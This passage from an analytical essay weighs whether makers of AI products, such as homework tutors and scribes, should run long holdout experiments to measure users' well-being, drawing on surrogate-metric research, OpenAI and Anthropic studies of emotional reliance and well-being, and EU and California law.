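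Surrogates have a good reputation at companies partly because they predict business metrics well. The Netflix review mentioned earlier, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), found that decisions based on the index matched the two-month results about 95% of the time. It also found that 79% of the launches the index recommended would have been right, and that the index identified 65% of the changes worth launching. These figures imply that only about 19 of the 200 tests had a clearly positive result after two months. The index would have identified 12 of them, missed 7 and wrongly recommended about 3 others. Never launching anything would have matched the two-month results about 90% of the time.

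Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company must run at least some long experiments to validate a surrogate, and that a surrogate is reliable only for changes of a similar kind. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome when a team tries to raise it directly. If pupils who return after seven days tend to stay for months, sending everyone a reminder on day seven will raise the day-seven return rate without making anyone more likely to stay. A homework company would therefore need to run a few six-month holdouts with well-being surveys before it could trust any surrogate, and few companies have run even one.

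### What AI companies report measuring

Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about well-being describes conversations rather than users' lives. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of emotional reliance, meaning heightened attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being.

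Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is attached in this way, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and describes its figures as current best estimates that may change materially.

The company also tests how its models reply. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, its automated graders scored the updated GPT-5 at 97% compliance with the desired behaviour, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. When clinicians rated the same replies on mental health topics, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so there is some doubt about what a good reply is.

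OpenAI then added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation, the test checks for replies that break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement on a version of the test for users under 18, but warns that scores on the test's hard cases don't indicate how often problems occur in ordinary use.

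These tests fill part of the gap that the GPT-4o update exposed. But a model can pass by telling a lonely user to ring a friend, even if the user never does. A tutor that never encourages attachment could still replace the classmates a pupil used to ask for help.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used an automated tool to analyse about 4.5 million conversations and classified 2.9% as affective, meaning that the user had an emotional or psychological need, such as advice about a relationship. Users tended to sound slightly more positive by the end, but the researchers point out that people may simply describe a problem first and then discuss it in calmer language. They also say they can't make causal claims about people's emotional lives, and had no data following the same people over time.

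In December 2026, Anthropic published a study of users' well-being. The company surveyed 2,192 paid participants in March and reached 624 of them again in September, according to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). The questions covered life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and people's sense of their own capabilities. Time spent with Claude and the number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of these. People who felt in control of their AI use scored higher, and those who felt resigned to it scored lower.

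With 2,192 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.04, so a strong link between heavy use and low well-being is unlikely among people like these. Using Claude could still affect well-being. If it makes people slightly lonelier but people with busy, satisfying lives use it more, the two could cancel out. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that the study had no comparison group of non-users and that only 28% of participants completed the second survey. It also reports that even the heaviest 1% of users showed no sign of lower well-being. If this means 1% of the participants, it is about 22 people, and the margin of error on their average is about 0.4 standard deviations.

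The average score for capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale over the six months, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the fall. HuffPost Greece mentions that many young people start a course or a job in September, which could make anyone feel less capable. Comparing users with a holdout group over the same months could have helped separate this seasonal effect from any effect of the product.

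No AI developer appears to have published a long holdout that measured loneliness or life satisfaction among users of a general-purpose assistant. The closest studies of live products are the randomised trials of the self-help apps Flourish and Mindsurf. They show that delaying access for randomly chosen users is practical for a small product, at least when its purpose is to improve well-being.

The law does little to fill the gap. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, which is again a count of events in chats. A homework app or an AI scribe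 would probably fall outside both laws, and neither requires a company to test experimentally whether its product makes people lonelier.

### Should a narrow product's maker measure this?

The case against measuring well-being is fairly strong for small companies. A note-taking company with 3,000 customers would be too small to detect an effect of 0.10 SD even if it put half of them in a holdout, because it would need about 6,400 customers at the response rate assumed above. It would therefore learn almost nothing from asking 3,000 people how lonely they are. Customers bought the software to take notes and may not want its maker asking about their friendships. The company could also leak the data or use it to find lonely people who might pay for an AI companion.

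A developer that measures its own product also has a conflict of interest. Platformer argues that OpenAI will be trying to increase people's overall dependence on its products even while it reduces emotional dependence among some distressed users. A homework company that discovered a harmful spillover would have to choose between publishing the finding and protecting its sales. The school districts suing Meta allege that it abandoned its deactivation research after an unwelcome result, which Meta disputes.

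Only the developer can randomise individual features, for example by giving half the pupils a friendlier tutor and keeping the rest on the old one. Outsiders can randomise access to the product as a whole, although defenders of company research say that only the developer can. A school authority can decide by lot which schools get an app first, and Zhao and colleagues randomised access to every major AI assistant by paying people to stop using them. But outsiders generally can't see the logs or reach people who have already stopped using the product.

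Only the company can randomise access and maintain the holdout group, but it can do both without collecting the sensitive data. University researchers could survey the pupils, keep their answers and publish the results whatever they are. Anthropic tested a related arrangement in 2026 with three outside research groups. Each group designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations and saw only aggregated results, and the contracts left the groups free to publish inconvenient findings. Anthropic found the programme slow and expensive, partly because of the privacy reviews, but concluded that understanding AI's effects on society is too big a job for AI companies alone. The pilot gave researchers data about chats but no power to randomise access, so a homework company would have to go further.

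How much a company should measure depends on its size and on what its product replaces. The maker of an AI scribe that mostly replaces typing has little reason to survey doctors about their friendships. A tutoring company with 100,000 pupils has enough users to detect a small effect on well-being, and its product could plausibly cause one. It could hold back its next major feature in 160 classes and have someone outside the company survey the pupils.
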